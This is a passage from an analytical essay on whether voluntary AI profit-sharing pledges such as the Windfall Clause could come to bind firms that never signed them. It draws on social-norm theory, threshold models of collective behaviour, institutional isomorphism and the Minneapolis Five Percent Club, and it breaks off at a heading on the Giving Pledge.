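# Whether voluntary AI sharing pledges can come to bind firms that never signed them

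## AI sharing pledges and the developers outside them

An AI sharing pledge is a voluntary public promise by an AI company or its owners to give part of their profits, shares or wealth to people outside the firm. Such pledges are a response to the fear that AI will take over much of the work people now do for a living, and that the income will go to the shareholders of a few companies. A pledge would distribute some of that income to everyone else without waiting for a legislature to tax it.

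A promise creates a duty only for whoever makes it. Suppose five companies are trying to build very capable AI, and four have promised a tenth of their profits to the public. The fifth, which has promised nothing, builds it first and takes most of the market. The four keep their promise, but their profits are now small, so the public receives little. A firm or person that has made a given pledge is its *signatory*, and one that could have made it but has not is an *outsider*. The open question is whether signatories' promises can ever come to constrain outsiders, and how tightly.

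The industry could plausibly end up looking like that crude example. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, points out that digital markets already favour large firms because one more customer costs so little to serve. AI may strengthen this advantage if systems can apply what they learn in one field to another, since a company would then gain by holding many kinds of data. The report adds that economists disagree about this. If skills transfer badly between fields, AI might produce a separate monopoly in each industry. Signatories would then probably hold some of the gains, so a partial set of pledges would still be worth having, and the outsider problem would be less severe than if one firm took nearly everything.

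### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause, which gives the Oxford report its title, is the most fully worked-out sharing pledge. A firm that signs it agrees to donate part of its future profits if they turn out to be enormous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to EA Forum's *windfall clause* entry. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper also titled *The Windfall Clause*, call it an *ex ante* commitment, meaning that firms would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of the money. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, place it midway between philanthropy, which depends on the donor's continuing goodwill, and taxation, which does not.

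Under the Clause, a signatory owes money to a *distributor*, a separate body that signs the contract as the other party and then spends the money or passes it on for the common good. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on private companies, but they define the relevant kind of firm broadly enough to include a university or even a nation that builds or uses AI capable of earning such profits. They leave the distributor's design mostly open, but ask that it spend effectively, answer to someone, and give the people it serves some voice. Having a separate party on the other side makes the Clause a contract, so a distributor could in principle sue a signatory that refused to pay.

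How much the signatory owes depends on its annual pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. As with income tax brackets, each rate in the report's schedule applies only to the profit within its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the numbers as an illustration and expect a final version to differ. The right-hand column below is calculated from their rates.

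| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate on the slice within the bracket | Share of all profits owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | about 18% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | about 47% |

In the report's example, a firm's profits equal 2% of world product. It owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on the rest. The payments come to 0.009% and 0.2% of world product, a total of 0.209%, or a little over 10% of the firm's profits. A firm earning $5 trillion in 2060 would owe about $488 billion if world product that year matched one projection of $268 trillion.

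On 2018 figures, O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company, the Saudi state oil firm Aramco, with profits above the 0.1% line. Apple stood at about 0.06%, though technology profits have grown a good deal since. They found no firm in history that would have reached the 20% bracket. They deliberately set the 1% rate in the bracket below close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. A firm that has made small payments for years will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound, and the distributor gets some practice while the sums are still modest.

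Company directors owe duties to shareholders, which raises the question of whether they may sign a sharing pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that they may under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. A court would judge the decision by its expected cost on the day of signing, and a small chance of a distant payment costs little. The argument seems sound for an early signatory. It is weaker for an outsider pressed to join late, when the profits are already in view, because the expected cost at signing would then be large. Delaware courts ask whether a corporate gift is reasonable and look for guidance to the federal limit on charitable deductions, 10% of taxable income. A firm with profits equal to 2% of world product would already owe about that much under the pledge.

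### Firms that do not sign

O'Keefe and colleagues wrote mainly about signatories, but three of their remarks concern non-signatories. In one hopeful remark, they see an emerging norm in the declarations by companies, officials and industry groups that they intend to develop AI ethically. They say a firm that signed a Windfall Clause would send a "convincing, costly signal" that it meant what it had declared, which would strengthen the international norm of using AI for the common good.

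A norm that spreads from a pledge to firms outside it may be too general to bind them. An outsider could honour a norm of "using AI for the common good" by selling discounted software to hospitals, without sharing any profit. Executives already talk in such general terms. Seger and colleagues quote Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, saying that it would be a failure if most of the value from AI went to a handful of companies on the American west coast, and they cite Demis Hassabis of DeepMind to similar effect. Neither man named an amount. The Clause could help, because the public can hold a firm to a published schedule of rates, but only if people expect outsiders to follow the schedule, rather than just share its general aim.

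The other weak point is the word "costly". Elsewhere in the report, O'Keefe and colleagues recommend the Clause to firms because its expected cost is small. Signing is then weak evidence of good intentions, and a rival learns mainly that the signer has accepted a remote obligation. This objection is partly answered by the fact that the obligation is a legal one and that the 1% bracket would require real payments well before any windfall.

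*The Windfall Clause* also argues that signatories must be able to compete with non-signatories. Otherwise the Clause would defeat its purpose by handing the market to the firms that declined to share. The paper argues that its schedule meets this requirement because heavy obligations fall only on a company earning more than 1% of world product, which would by definition be extremely competitive. This is true, but it mostly shows that a company that had already won could afford to pay. It doesn't show that a signatory would be as likely to win as a non-signatory, because companies compete for funding and staff years before the profits arrive.

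The third remark, about investment, takes up that point, and O'Keefe and colleagues treat it as a serious objection to their own proposal. An investor choosing between two AI companies will notice that the one that hasn't signed can offer a higher return. If both had the same chance of earning 10% of world product, the signatory would hand over about 18% of its profits in that outcome, according to the table, and the outsider none. This would hardly matter to an investor who thought such outcomes remote, but one who was buying the shares because of them would want a discount of roughly that size before choosing the signatory.

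O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could pay the distributor in shares instead of cash, and could sell new investors preferred shares with a prior claim on any windfall. It is hard to see how this solves the problem of new investors wanting a discount. If the new shares are exempt from the obligation, each round of fundraising shrinks it. A company with 100 shares when it signs and 300 exempt shares issued afterwards would owe the top rate of 50% on only a quarter of its profits, or 12.5% overall. If the new shares carry the obligation, new investors will still want a discount. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the matter to future economic analysis and say that if the Clause unavoidably creates perverse incentives, it may not be worth pursuing.

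*The Windfall Clause* is more convincing on a related worry, that a signatory might sell its valuable AI systems to a firm that hasn't signed and so put the windfall outside the Clause. The sale price would count as the signatory's profit, so the Clause would apply to it, and shareholders would lose by selling the systems for less than their full value. But if an engineer resigns to join a non-signatory, or a fund buys the non-signatory's stock instead, the signatory receives no payment to which the Clause could apply.

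How far investment would drift to firms that haven't signed depends on how much of a windfall investors expect those firms to keep. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company that captured a windfall without having signed anything would face immense pressure for taxation or outright expropriation, because wealth would be so concentrated and many people might be out of work. An investor who believed this would see little advantage in a firm that hadn't signed, since it would end up paying anyway.

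### The promises that exist now

No developer has publicly announced signing a Windfall Clause. The Metaculus question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020) resolved No in February 2025, and the plans described in Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, an Associated Press survey from October 2026, do not include one. Unfamiliarity can hardly be the reason, since OpenAI helped to fund the 2020 report, and by 2023 three of its six authors held governance posts at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, as noted in Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income*. The existing promises are looser and take several forms. A charitable foundation may hold a stake in the developer, as at OpenAI. Founders may pledge their own fortunes. Anthropic's have promised 80% of their wealth, according to Hürriyet Daily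 News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*, and Elon Musk has said he will donate some shares of SpaceX. A company may also set up its own fund, as in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which commits 5% of the firm's shares, subject to stockholder approval, to an entity that Anthropic wholly owns. A company with such a fund both makes the promise and owns the recipient, whereas a Windfall Clause would direct the money to an independent distributor.

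### When a practice becomes a norm

Promises made by several developers at about the same time do not yet amount to a norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave the most widely used account of the difference in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) and developed it in *Norms in the Wild* (2017). She defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe both that enough of the others who matter to them follow it (an *empirical expectation*) and that enough of those others think people ought to follow it and may punish those who don't (a *normative expectation*).

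Someone who tips in a restaurant because other diners tip, and because the waiter and her friends would think badly of her otherwise, is following a social norm. Her tipping is conditional, and she might stop if she lost either belief. Driving on the same side of the road as everyone else follows what Bicchieri calls a *descriptive norm*, because the other drivers' behaviour is reason enough, whether or not anyone would disapprove. A person who gives to charity out of conviction, and would go on giving if nobody else did and nobody approved, is following a moral rule of her own.

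It is hard to tell from pledges alone whether founders are under pressure to make them. Five founders who each pledge from conviction produce the same list as five who are each responding to the other four, but only in the second case is there pressure that a sixth founder might feel. Evidence of what the signatories would have done if the others had stayed silent would help distinguish the two cases, but it is seldom on record.

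Bicchieri also allows that a norm can exist while hardly anyone obeys it, because enough people may be willing to follow it if others do, and each may be waiting for the others. A norm of sharing AI profits could already be in this state, since executives readily say that the gains should be spread widely. That would be fairly encouraging, because only visible compliance would be missing. But compliance with a sharing pledge is unusually hard to see. Under a Windfall Clause, large payments fall due only after a windfall, so for many years rivals could see one another sign but not make those payments. The small payments in the 1% bracket would help somewhat, as would gifts of shares made today.

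It is also unclear whose expectations count. Bicchieri ties a norm to a *reference network*, the set of people whose conduct and opinions a person takes into account. For the head of an AI company, that might be a few rival executives, the company's own researchers, or its investors. The general public may hold strong views about sharing and still be outside the network. A firm that never signed could be indifferent to what other developers think but care a great deal about what its engineers think, or the reverse.

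### Four degrees of binding

"Binding" a firm that never signed a pledge can mean four things, from weakest to strongest: the firm imitates those that signed, it risks its reputation by not complying, its partners or staff demand that it comply, or the law requires it to.

With **imitation**, outsiders make similar promises because others have made them. This barely binds them, because they choose their own terms, which may be much softer than the original, and can drop them without penalty. Imitators need only empirical expectations (beliefs about what other firms will do), and sometimes not even those, since a company may copy a rival's pledge simply because it drew good press.

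**Reputational cost** begins when staying out damages an outsider's standing with journalists, officials or customers, because people now hold a normative expectation that the firm *should* have promised. This penalty for abstaining is different from a reward for signing. O'Keefe and colleagues list rewards for signatories, such as public goodwill and a friendlier government, and describe signing as supererogatory, meaning beyond what duty requires. A firm earns that kind of praise only while most people agree that it has no duty to sign. If sharing became expected, the praise would fade and blame for abstaining would have to replace it as the motive, but the praise might fade before the blame developed.

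**Demand from partners or staff** means that someone the outsider needs will deal with it only if it adopts a pledge. An investor might refuse to fund a company without one, or researchers might refuse to join. The outsider then risks losing funding or staff, whether or not the public notices. Skilled researchers are scarce and expensive, so they have some leverage. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. If anything like that held among AI researchers, an outsider would have to pay higher wages for as long as it went without a pledge. But the study compared firms' general reputations, and a company can earn a good reputation in many ways other than sharing profits.

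A legislature can impose a duty to share even if few firms have promised to and firms don't expect it of one another. O'Keefe and colleagues say that a private contract cannot override a tax, and they tentatively recommend that a suitable tax replace a signatory's obligations under the Clause. Yet they also tell firms that signing may make governments less inclined to tax them heavily. If a few signatories' promises persuaded legislators that the industry was already sharing, firms that had promised nothing could benefit from the lighter taxes too. A national tax also applies only to firms the government can reach and mostly benefits that country's own citizens, which is a large part of why O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a contract that could pay out across borders. A developer based elsewhere may therefore be outside both the pledge and the law.

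## How an expectation spreads to people who never agreed to it

Without a law, a developer that has promised nothing will share its profits only if other people's example or disapproval leads it to do so. Social scientists have studied this kind of influence among countries that gave women the vote, crowds close to rioting, and companies that copied one another's departments. Their work suggests why a rule can spread far beyond the people who first accepted it, and why it can stop at the first adopter.

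### From advocacy to habit

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) describe the spread of norms among states as a life cycle of three stages (emergence, cascade and internalisation) and argue that different people and motives drive each one.

A norm emerges when advocates, known as norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of states to adopt it. One example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Commanders at the time treated captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war, and Dunant's circle had to convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims. Advocates also need an organisation to work from, and they usually need to get the norm written into rules, because written rules define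 what counts as a violation.

In a *norm cascade*, each new adopter makes adoption more likely for the rest, and governments begin to accept the norm without much pressure from their own citizens. Finnemore and Sikkink think "contagion" is too passive a word for this, because states and campaigners already committed to the norm press others to adopt it, praising those that comply and censuring those that don't. Leaders give way because they want their government to look legitimate, to belong, or to be well thought of. If enough states adopt a norm, it can become part of what it means to be, for example, a liberal state, and a government proud of being liberal must then comply or give up the description. A sharing norm could work on AI companies in the same way if people came to think that a responsible firm shares some of its windfall.

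At the internalisation stage, people take the norm for granted. Few now debate, for example, whether women should vote or whether medics deserve protection in war. The idea that AI firms should share their profits is nowhere near this stage.

Finnemore and Sikkink claim that a tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade, and this is the claim that matters to an outsider. They report that norms rarely tip before about a third of states have adopted them. Their main case, women's suffrage, draws on a statistical study. Campaigners had won the vote in twenty states by 1930, more than eighty years after the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls in 1848. Those twenty were roughly a third of the states that existed in 1930, and some forty-eight countries followed in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations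 at home, but after 1930 countries did so without any. In their other case, 60 states, again about a third, supported a ban on land mines by May 1997, and by their count 124 had accepted the Ottawa treaty by December.

The figure of one third is less certain than the change in who adopted. Any norm that most states eventually accept must pass one third on the way, and a researcher looking back at a steepening curve will find a bend somewhere. A fair test would also need norms that reached one third and then stalled. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody had a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when one would, and that many norms never get that far. The campaign against alcohol failed, although many of its organisers also worked on the successful campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. Among six AI developers, one third would be two firms, and it would be rash to expect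 a cascade on that basis.

In their account, a norm needs the support of critical states as well as a large number of states. A state is *critical* if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it, but it may also be critical because of its moral standing, like South Africa under Nelson Mandela in the land-mine campaign. France and Britain, which both produced mines, announced their support for the treaty in mid-1997, shortly before the cascade. The norm spread even though the United States refused to join. Petrova, who studied the land-mine treaty and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, argues that new norms can spread partly because great powers oppose them.

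The landmine example is less encouraging for AI than it sounds. Each country that gives up mines makes some ground safer, whatever the United States does. But a sharing norm has largely failed if one firm earns most of the windfall and refuses to share it, even if many other developers have signed.

When the United States refused, its officials explained why they felt compelled to go on using mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take the explanation as a sign that the officials recognised the norm, since otherwise they would have had nothing to justify. AI firms outside a pledge could show a similar sign long before they pay anything. A firm that publishes its reasons for not pledging, or describes its free products as its own way of sharing, has noticed that people expect something of it, though it may still decline to pay, just as the United States went on using mines.

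Finnemore and Sikkink also cite arguments that clear, specific norms spread better than vague ones, which favours a pledge with a published schedule of rates. Work they cite by Sikkink and Margaret Keck found that norms are most effective across cultures when they promise legal equality of opportunity or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially if the chain from cause to effect is short. A duty to share profits does neither. Someone who loses a job to AI may suffer badly, but the chain from a developer's profits to that person's rent runs through an employer, a labour market and a tax system.

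### Thresholds

A figure for all states together can't explain why one country moves early and another waits. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models such differences. A person's *threshold* is the number or share of others who must act before she will. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for her. In Granovetter's main example, a riot, someone with little to fear from arrest breaks the first window, and a respectable citizen waits until the crowd is large. He applies the same idea to strikes, voting and walking out of boring lectures. AI developers would have different thresholds too, partly because a firm that expects to owe a large sum has more reason to wait than one that expects to owe nothing.

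Suppose six developers are considering the same sharing pledge, and each looks only at how many others have already signed.

| Developer | Signatories it must see first | What happens | What happens if B must see two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Signs first | Signs first |
| B | 1 | Signs after A, making two | Sees one, never signs |
| C | 2 | Signs after B | Sees one, never signs |
| D | 2 | Signs after B, making four with C | Sees one, never signs |
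| E | 4 | Signs fifth | Sees one, never signs |
| F | 6 | Never signs | Never signs |

Five of the firms sign, but F never does because it would need to see six signatories and there are only five other firms. If B waits for two signatories instead of one, A still signs, but no firm is willing to be second. The pledge then ends with a single signatory, even though the average threshold has risen only from 2.5 to about 2.7.

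Granovetter writes the general rule as r(t + 1) = G(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by round t and G(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower. The spread stops when a round adds nobody. Among the original six firms, the number of signatories goes from one to two, four and then five, and stays at five because no firm has a threshold of exactly five. With the more cautious B, the number stays at one from the first round on.

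Granovetter's own example has 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. Everyone riots. But if someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only one person does. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as a demented troublemaker watched by solid citizens, though the two crowds are almost identical. Someone who saw only one firm sign a sharing pledge could similarly conclude, wrongly, that the industry opposed sharing, when four more firms would have signed if others had. Bicchieri has this situation in mind when she allows that a norm can exist while hardly anyone obeys it.

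Similar jumps occur when thresholds are distributed more smoothly. Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds for joining a riot that followed a bell curve with an average of 25, then widened the curve while keeping the average fixed. The final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2. Someone who knew only the average threshold could not have predicted either result.

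One more signature may be enough to restart a stalled pledge. In the table's last column, if B, C or D signed for reasons of its own, the count would reach two and the cascade would continue as far as E. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, show that chance behaviour of this kind can set off a cascade in a group that would otherwise stay stuck. But the effect is weaker in smaller groups, so six developers probably shouldn't rely on it. They could do better by signing together, or by each signing on condition that two others do. A contract can include such a condition, even though people in Granovetter's model respond only to what others have already done.

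Granovetter also considers cases where some people influence a person more than others do. Suppose a woman will join a riot once 50% of the crowd is rioting. If 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, she stays out. But if 20 of the 100 are her friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and she gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger, the weighted count is 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and she joins. Similarly, a developer that ignores start-ups but watches one rival closely would react more to that rival's signature than to several others. This is a reason to find out who belongs to a developer's reference network before counting signatories.

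The basic model doesn't let people leave, but companies can withdraw from pledges. If A withdrew after five firms had signed, E would see only three other signatories and would withdraw too. B, C and D would stay, since each would still see two others. If B then left, C and D would each see only one other signatory and would also withdraw, leaving the pledge with no signatories.

F is the hardest case, because no number of signatures will persuade it. Something has to lower its threshold, such as a threatened tax or the loss of staff it needs. Granovetter takes thresholds as given and says his model doesn't explain where they come from. The praise and censure that Finnemore and Sikkink describe are attempts to lower them, so the two accounts fit together fairly well. A cascade can spread a pledge to the firms that were waiting for others to join, but then someone has to pressure the rest.

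### An experiment with committed minorities

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a committed minority can overturn a convention that everyone else follows. The researchers recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw a picture of the same face. In each round, each player was randomly paired with an anonymous partner, and both typed a name for the face. They gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. Players secretly working for the researchers then all began entering the same alternative name and stuck to it.

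In five of the groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and by the final round only 6% of the other players on average were using the new name. In the other five, where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, most of the other players switched, and in some groups all of them did. The new name failed to spread in one group but spread in another that had just one more confederate. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point lay between the two. A simple model, in which each player uses whichever name she has met most often in about the last dozen rounds, predicts a tipping point close to this.

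Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25% as universal, and in their model the figure rises to about 40% if players remember their last hundred rounds. A more basic reason to doubt that a quarter of an industry could convert the rest to sharing is that the incentives differ. The players had no reason to prefer one name to the other, and once enough partners had switched, anyone who kept the old name lost money. A company that signs a sharing pledge gives up money however many others sign, so one that holds out after its rivals have signed keeps its money and may look more attractive to investors. Holding out will hurt it only if people punish it, and if even the heaviest penalty is smaller than the cost of the pledge, no committed minority would be large enough to persuade it to sign.

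*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola and colleagues, 2018) describes simulations in which players valued a match on the old name twice as much as a match on the new one, and a committed minority could still win the others over. This is relevant to companies that resist a practice because they are used to another. But the simulated players earned nothing unless they matched, so the result doesn't extend to situations where a company does better by acting differently from the others.

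The confederates also had no stake in the outcome and never wavered, whereas a signatory's board has to renew its commitment each time the pledge becomes burdensome. The players were anonymous equals, while the handful of AI developers know one another by name and differ enormously in size. The experiment is good evidence that tipping points occur in real groups and that one person can determine whether a group tips, but it gives little idea of how many developers would have to sign before another felt obliged to.

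### Why companies come to resemble one another

Companies also respond to people outside their own industry. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field alike. *Coercive* pressure comes from governments and other organisations a firm depends on, as when a funder insists on a policy. *Mimetic* pressure arises when managers are unsure what works and copy a firm that seems successful. *Normative* pressure comes from professions, whose members learn common standards in training and take them from one employer to the next. Bicchieri uses "normative" more broadly, since her normative expectations need not come from a profession.

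Mimetic pressure is probably the easiest kind to create among AI developers. None of them can be sure what the public will demand of a company with a windfall, and copying a rival's promise is an easy way to guess. But a company that copies a pledge also copies its defects. If the best-known pledge lets the company decide when and whom to pay, later ones will probably do the same.

Coercive pressure can hold a firm to stricter terms, because it includes both the law and the demands of investors or large customers. But a developer depends heavily on investors while it is losing money, and much less once it has the enormous profits that a sharing pledge concerns. Partners who want a commitment would therefore have to insist on it early, when it still looks hypothetical.

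Normative pressure would come mainly from researchers, who could carry an expectation of sharing from one employer to the next. This pressure seems more likely to spread a professional standard for testing systems before release than one for sharing profits, because engineers have no obvious place to learn what fraction of its profits a company owes the public.

Even when all three pressures succeed, the resemblance may be superficial. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt the departments, policies and programmes that society regards as proper because these bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they work. Its examples include personnel departments and research units. Living up to such policies often conflicts with efficiency, so managers adopt them in public and leave daily work unchanged, which is called *decoupling*. Decoupling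 doesn't require anyone to lie because, according to Meyer and Rowan, "confidence and good faith" take the place of inspection.

A sharing pledge would be easy to decouple from practice. A company could appoint a head of public benefit, set up a foundation and publish an annual report, while its accountants defined profit so that little ever fell due. If the large payments are many years off, an empty pledge and a sincere one look the same until then. A firm that signs only to stop criticism also has a strong incentive to pay as little as it can, so a successful pressure campaign might add signatories while lowering the average value of their promises. Decoupling would be harder if the pledge required audited payments to an independent recipient with a right to sue, whereas a fund that the company owns would depend more on the company's good faith.

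Even decoupled promises can help critics. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that campaigners do much of their work by pointing to gaps between what leaders profess and what they do, and a company that has signed an empty pledge has given its critics a text to quote. This leverage works only on firms that have made a promise, because critics of a firm that has said nothing must first persuade people that it owes anything.

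### Whether one signature leads to another

In *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling*, a review of this research, Boxenbaum notes that many researchers reversed DiMaggio and Powell's argument by treating similarity among organisations as the cause of a practice's spread rather than a result. Observers of sharing pledges could easily make a related error if they see the number of signatories rise and conclude that each signature helped bring about the next.

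In the six-firm example, the number of signatories rose from one to two, four and then five. If each round is a year, the same figures could appear if five boards had favoured sharing from the start and had finished their legal reviews in different years. This is *selection*, in which willing firms sign for their own reasons. Or legislators might have proposed a windfall tax, and five firms might have signed to head it off as the bill advanced. Or one law firm might have recommended the pledge to five clients in turn. On a chart, all of these look the same as *influence*, in which one firm's signing changes what others do.

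Without A's signature, no firm in the threshold example signs, because every other firm is waiting for at least one signatory. If four boards had each decided independently to sign, they would do so without A, and their signatures would put no pressure on F. If the firms signed because of a proposed tax, F might sign when the tax threatened it too, but the others might lose interest once the bill failed. If they signed because they shared an adviser, F's decision could depend on whom it hires.

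The best evidence would come from comparing how many firms signed the pledge after campaigners or peers pressed them to with how many signed among firms that nobody pressed but that were similar in size, profits, ownership and past giving. If 12 of 20 pressed firms signed and 11 of 20 others did, the pressure made little difference. If only 3 of the others signed, it probably made a large one.

Such comparisons can mislead in both directions. Campaigners tend to choose targets they expect to give way, which makes pressure look more effective than it is. They could avoid this by choosing at random which firms to approach first. News of a campaign may also frighten some firms in the comparison group into signing, which makes pressure look less effective than it is. There are far too few leading AI developers for a comparison of this kind, so any good evidence will have to come from other industries.

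Weaker evidence is easier to collect. If firms are influencing one another, they should sign soon after the rivals they watch, whereas a common threat would make signatures cluster around legislative votes. Nearly identical wording in pledges from firms with the same lawyers would suggest that the lawyers played a role. Interviews and board minutes might help, though executives have a motive to say they acted from conviction.

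A change in the kind of adopter is also informative. The suffrage study found that countries without a strong women's movement began to adopt women's suffrage after 1930. Selection alone doesn't easily explain this, because the earlier pattern suggested that these countries were unwilling. A common cause is still possible, however. Several countries wrote new constitutions after the Second World War, which may have led many of them to extend the vote at about the same time without being influenced by one another.

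Researchers would also have to look at payments, not just signatures. If firms pressed to sign do so more often than firms left alone but give no more, the campaign has spread the pledge without increasing sharing. An outsider might also refuse to sign but give more after its rivals pledged, and a count of signatories would miss that change.

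## Two giving pledges: Minneapolis companies and the world's billionaires

In 1976 a group of companies in Minneapolis and St. Paul promised to give 5% of their pre-tax profit to charity every year. In 2010 a group of American billionaires promised to give away at least half of their fortunes. Both promises were voluntary and public, and the founders of each hoped to set an example for people who hadn't signed. They are close precedents for an AI sharing pledge because signatories give up money that non-signatories can keep.

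### The Five Percent Club

The Minneapolis companies took their percentage from the Dayton family's department store firm, which later became Target. Kenneth Dayton (1979), who had run the firm, told an audience that it had begun systematic giving more than sixty years earlier. It gave 5% of pre-tax profit, which was then the most that tax law allowed a company to deduct. Dayton saw no conflict between giving and profit, since he thought a company earned most in the long run by serving everyone it dealt with. A club would have been unnecessary if other managers had agreed with him, but American companies gave only about 1% of pre-tax profit on average, and a significant minority gave almost nothing (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

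Twenty-three companies founded the Five Percent Club in 1976. According to the Minneapolis Regional Chamber, the business association that now runs it, they wanted to recognise charitable giving and set an example for other Minnesota companies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Peter Hutchinson, who ran the Dayton company's foundation for many years, traced the idea to tithing, the religious practice of giving away a tenth of one's income. Dayton eventually accommodated companies that wanted to give only 2%, and by 1986 the Twin Cities had both 2% and 5% clubs. The programme survives as the Minnesota Keystone Program and, according to the Star Tribune, honours any company that gives 2% or more.

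The 2% tier made the pledge easier to join, but membership came to mean somewhat less. A company that gives 2% still gives about twice the national average of the 1980s. But an outsider who feels pressure to join now feels pressure to give only 2%, and the founders' 5% has become optional. The organisers of an AI pledge would face the same choice between a high rate and wider membership if the first few signatories accepted high rates and nobody followed.

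The Minneapolis Regional Chamber's accounting rules are also lenient. A company that calculates its earnings by location may count only its local earnings, and one with volatile profits may use a three-year average. Gifts from an affiliated foundation count, and the owners of a closely held business may add their personal donations. Each rule is reasonable for a programme meant to encourage local giving, but in an AI pledge, the local earnings rule would let a developer leave out most of a worldwide windfall.

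Business leaders in Denver founded a 2% Club in 1990 on the Minneapolis model, according to LittleSis' *The Two Percent Club*. But the manager of the Keystone programme told the Star Tribune that hers was the only one of its kind in the country. If that is roughly right, the idea has hardly spread in half a century, although any chamber of commerce could have copied it cheaply.

### What moved Twin Cities companies to give

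Dayton's firm was giving 5% long before there was a club to join, so the club's existence doesn't show that it changed anyone's behaviour. The sociologist Joseph Galaskiewicz spent the 1980s trying to find out why some local companies gave more than others. *Corporate-Nonprofit Linkages in Minneapolis-St. Paul* (Galaskiewicz, 1990) describes interviews in 1980 and 1981, and again in 1988 and 1989, with chief executives, the staff who ran company giving, charity managers and prominent residents. The later round of research reached about 800 people. The researchers asked the prominent residents to name the leaders of corporate philanthropy, and *The study of a business elite and corporate philanthropy* explains how they then measured those leaders' effect on local giving.

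Galaskiewicz's main result in *Social Organization of an Urban Grants Economy* (1985) was that companies tended to give more if their chief executives had personal ties to these leaders. Such an executive would meet people who gave generously and thought others should too, and so would form both of the beliefs that Bicchieri considers necessary for a social norm.

Galaskiewicz and the sociologist Ronald Burt also studied contributions officers, the employees who advise a company on which charities to fund. An officer's opinion of a charity tended to match the opinions of officers in similar positions in the local network, even if they rarely talked to each other. People in similar positions are often rivals for the same standing, so the officers seem to have been keeping up with competitors more than being persuaded by friends. AI executives might watch each other in the same way. But the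 finding is about which charities officers thought worthy, and a company can adopt its rival's favourite charity without giving as much.

The evidence did not support two other explanations for company giving. If companies gave in order to advertise, those that sold mainly to consumers should have given more, but Galaskiewicz's later comparison, *An urban grants economy revisited* (1997), found no such effect in either period. Companies that relied heavily on labour might also have given more, to please a large workforce, but they gave less, and the gap was wider at the end of the decade.

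The link between an executive's friends and his company's gifts has other possible explanations. Giving may help executives enter elite circles, so that the friendships follow the gifts. Or a company's age and deep local roots may explain both its generosity and its connections. Guthrie and McQuarrie (2008), in *Providing for the public good*, also point out that Galaskiewicz studied only one metropolitan area, so he couldn't compare it with places where business leaders organised differently.

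Turnover among the elite offers a partial test of whether giving depended on a few families who had grown up together. If it did, giving should have weakened as newcomers arrived. The prominent residents of 1989 were less likely than those of 1981 to have been born in Minnesota, and they seemed somewhat less attached to the area. Yet among companies with at least 1,500 employees, average contributions rose faster than inflation. Smaller companies gave less in the late 1980s than in 1979–81, even before adjusting for inflation. The difference may be because heads of large companies had more contact with the philanthropic leaders, or because large companies had a better decade.

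Galaskiewicz also considered whether the giving lasted because of company culture. In his grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, he proposed that companies would give more if an ethic of social responsibility had become part of their culture, whatever their profits and their executives' friendships. This would have been internalisation, the last stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle, and the most encouraging outcome for anyone who wants a sharing norm to last without constant campaigning. But in his 1997 article he found no sign that executives' networks had lost influence over giving. After more than a decade of the club, it seems, chief executives' social ties still influenced how their companies gave.

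The local elite also disagreed about whether companies had a duty to give. In 1989 the leaders of corporate philanthropy were more likely than the wider elite to call giving a moral obligation. The wider elite was also more open to cause-related marketing, in which a company ties a donation to the sale of a product. So the people most convinced of the duty were those already persuading others to give, and an outsider could find many respected people who regarded giving as optional.

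The amounts were also modest. Large public companies in the Twin Cities gave between 0.10% and 0.12% of their revenue throughout the period. For a company whose pre-tax profit is between 5% and 10% of revenue, that is between 1% and 2.4% of profit. This rough conversion suggests that the typical large company gave far less than 5% of its profit, even in the club's home city and with the club's members included in the average.

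### Who signed the Giving Pledge

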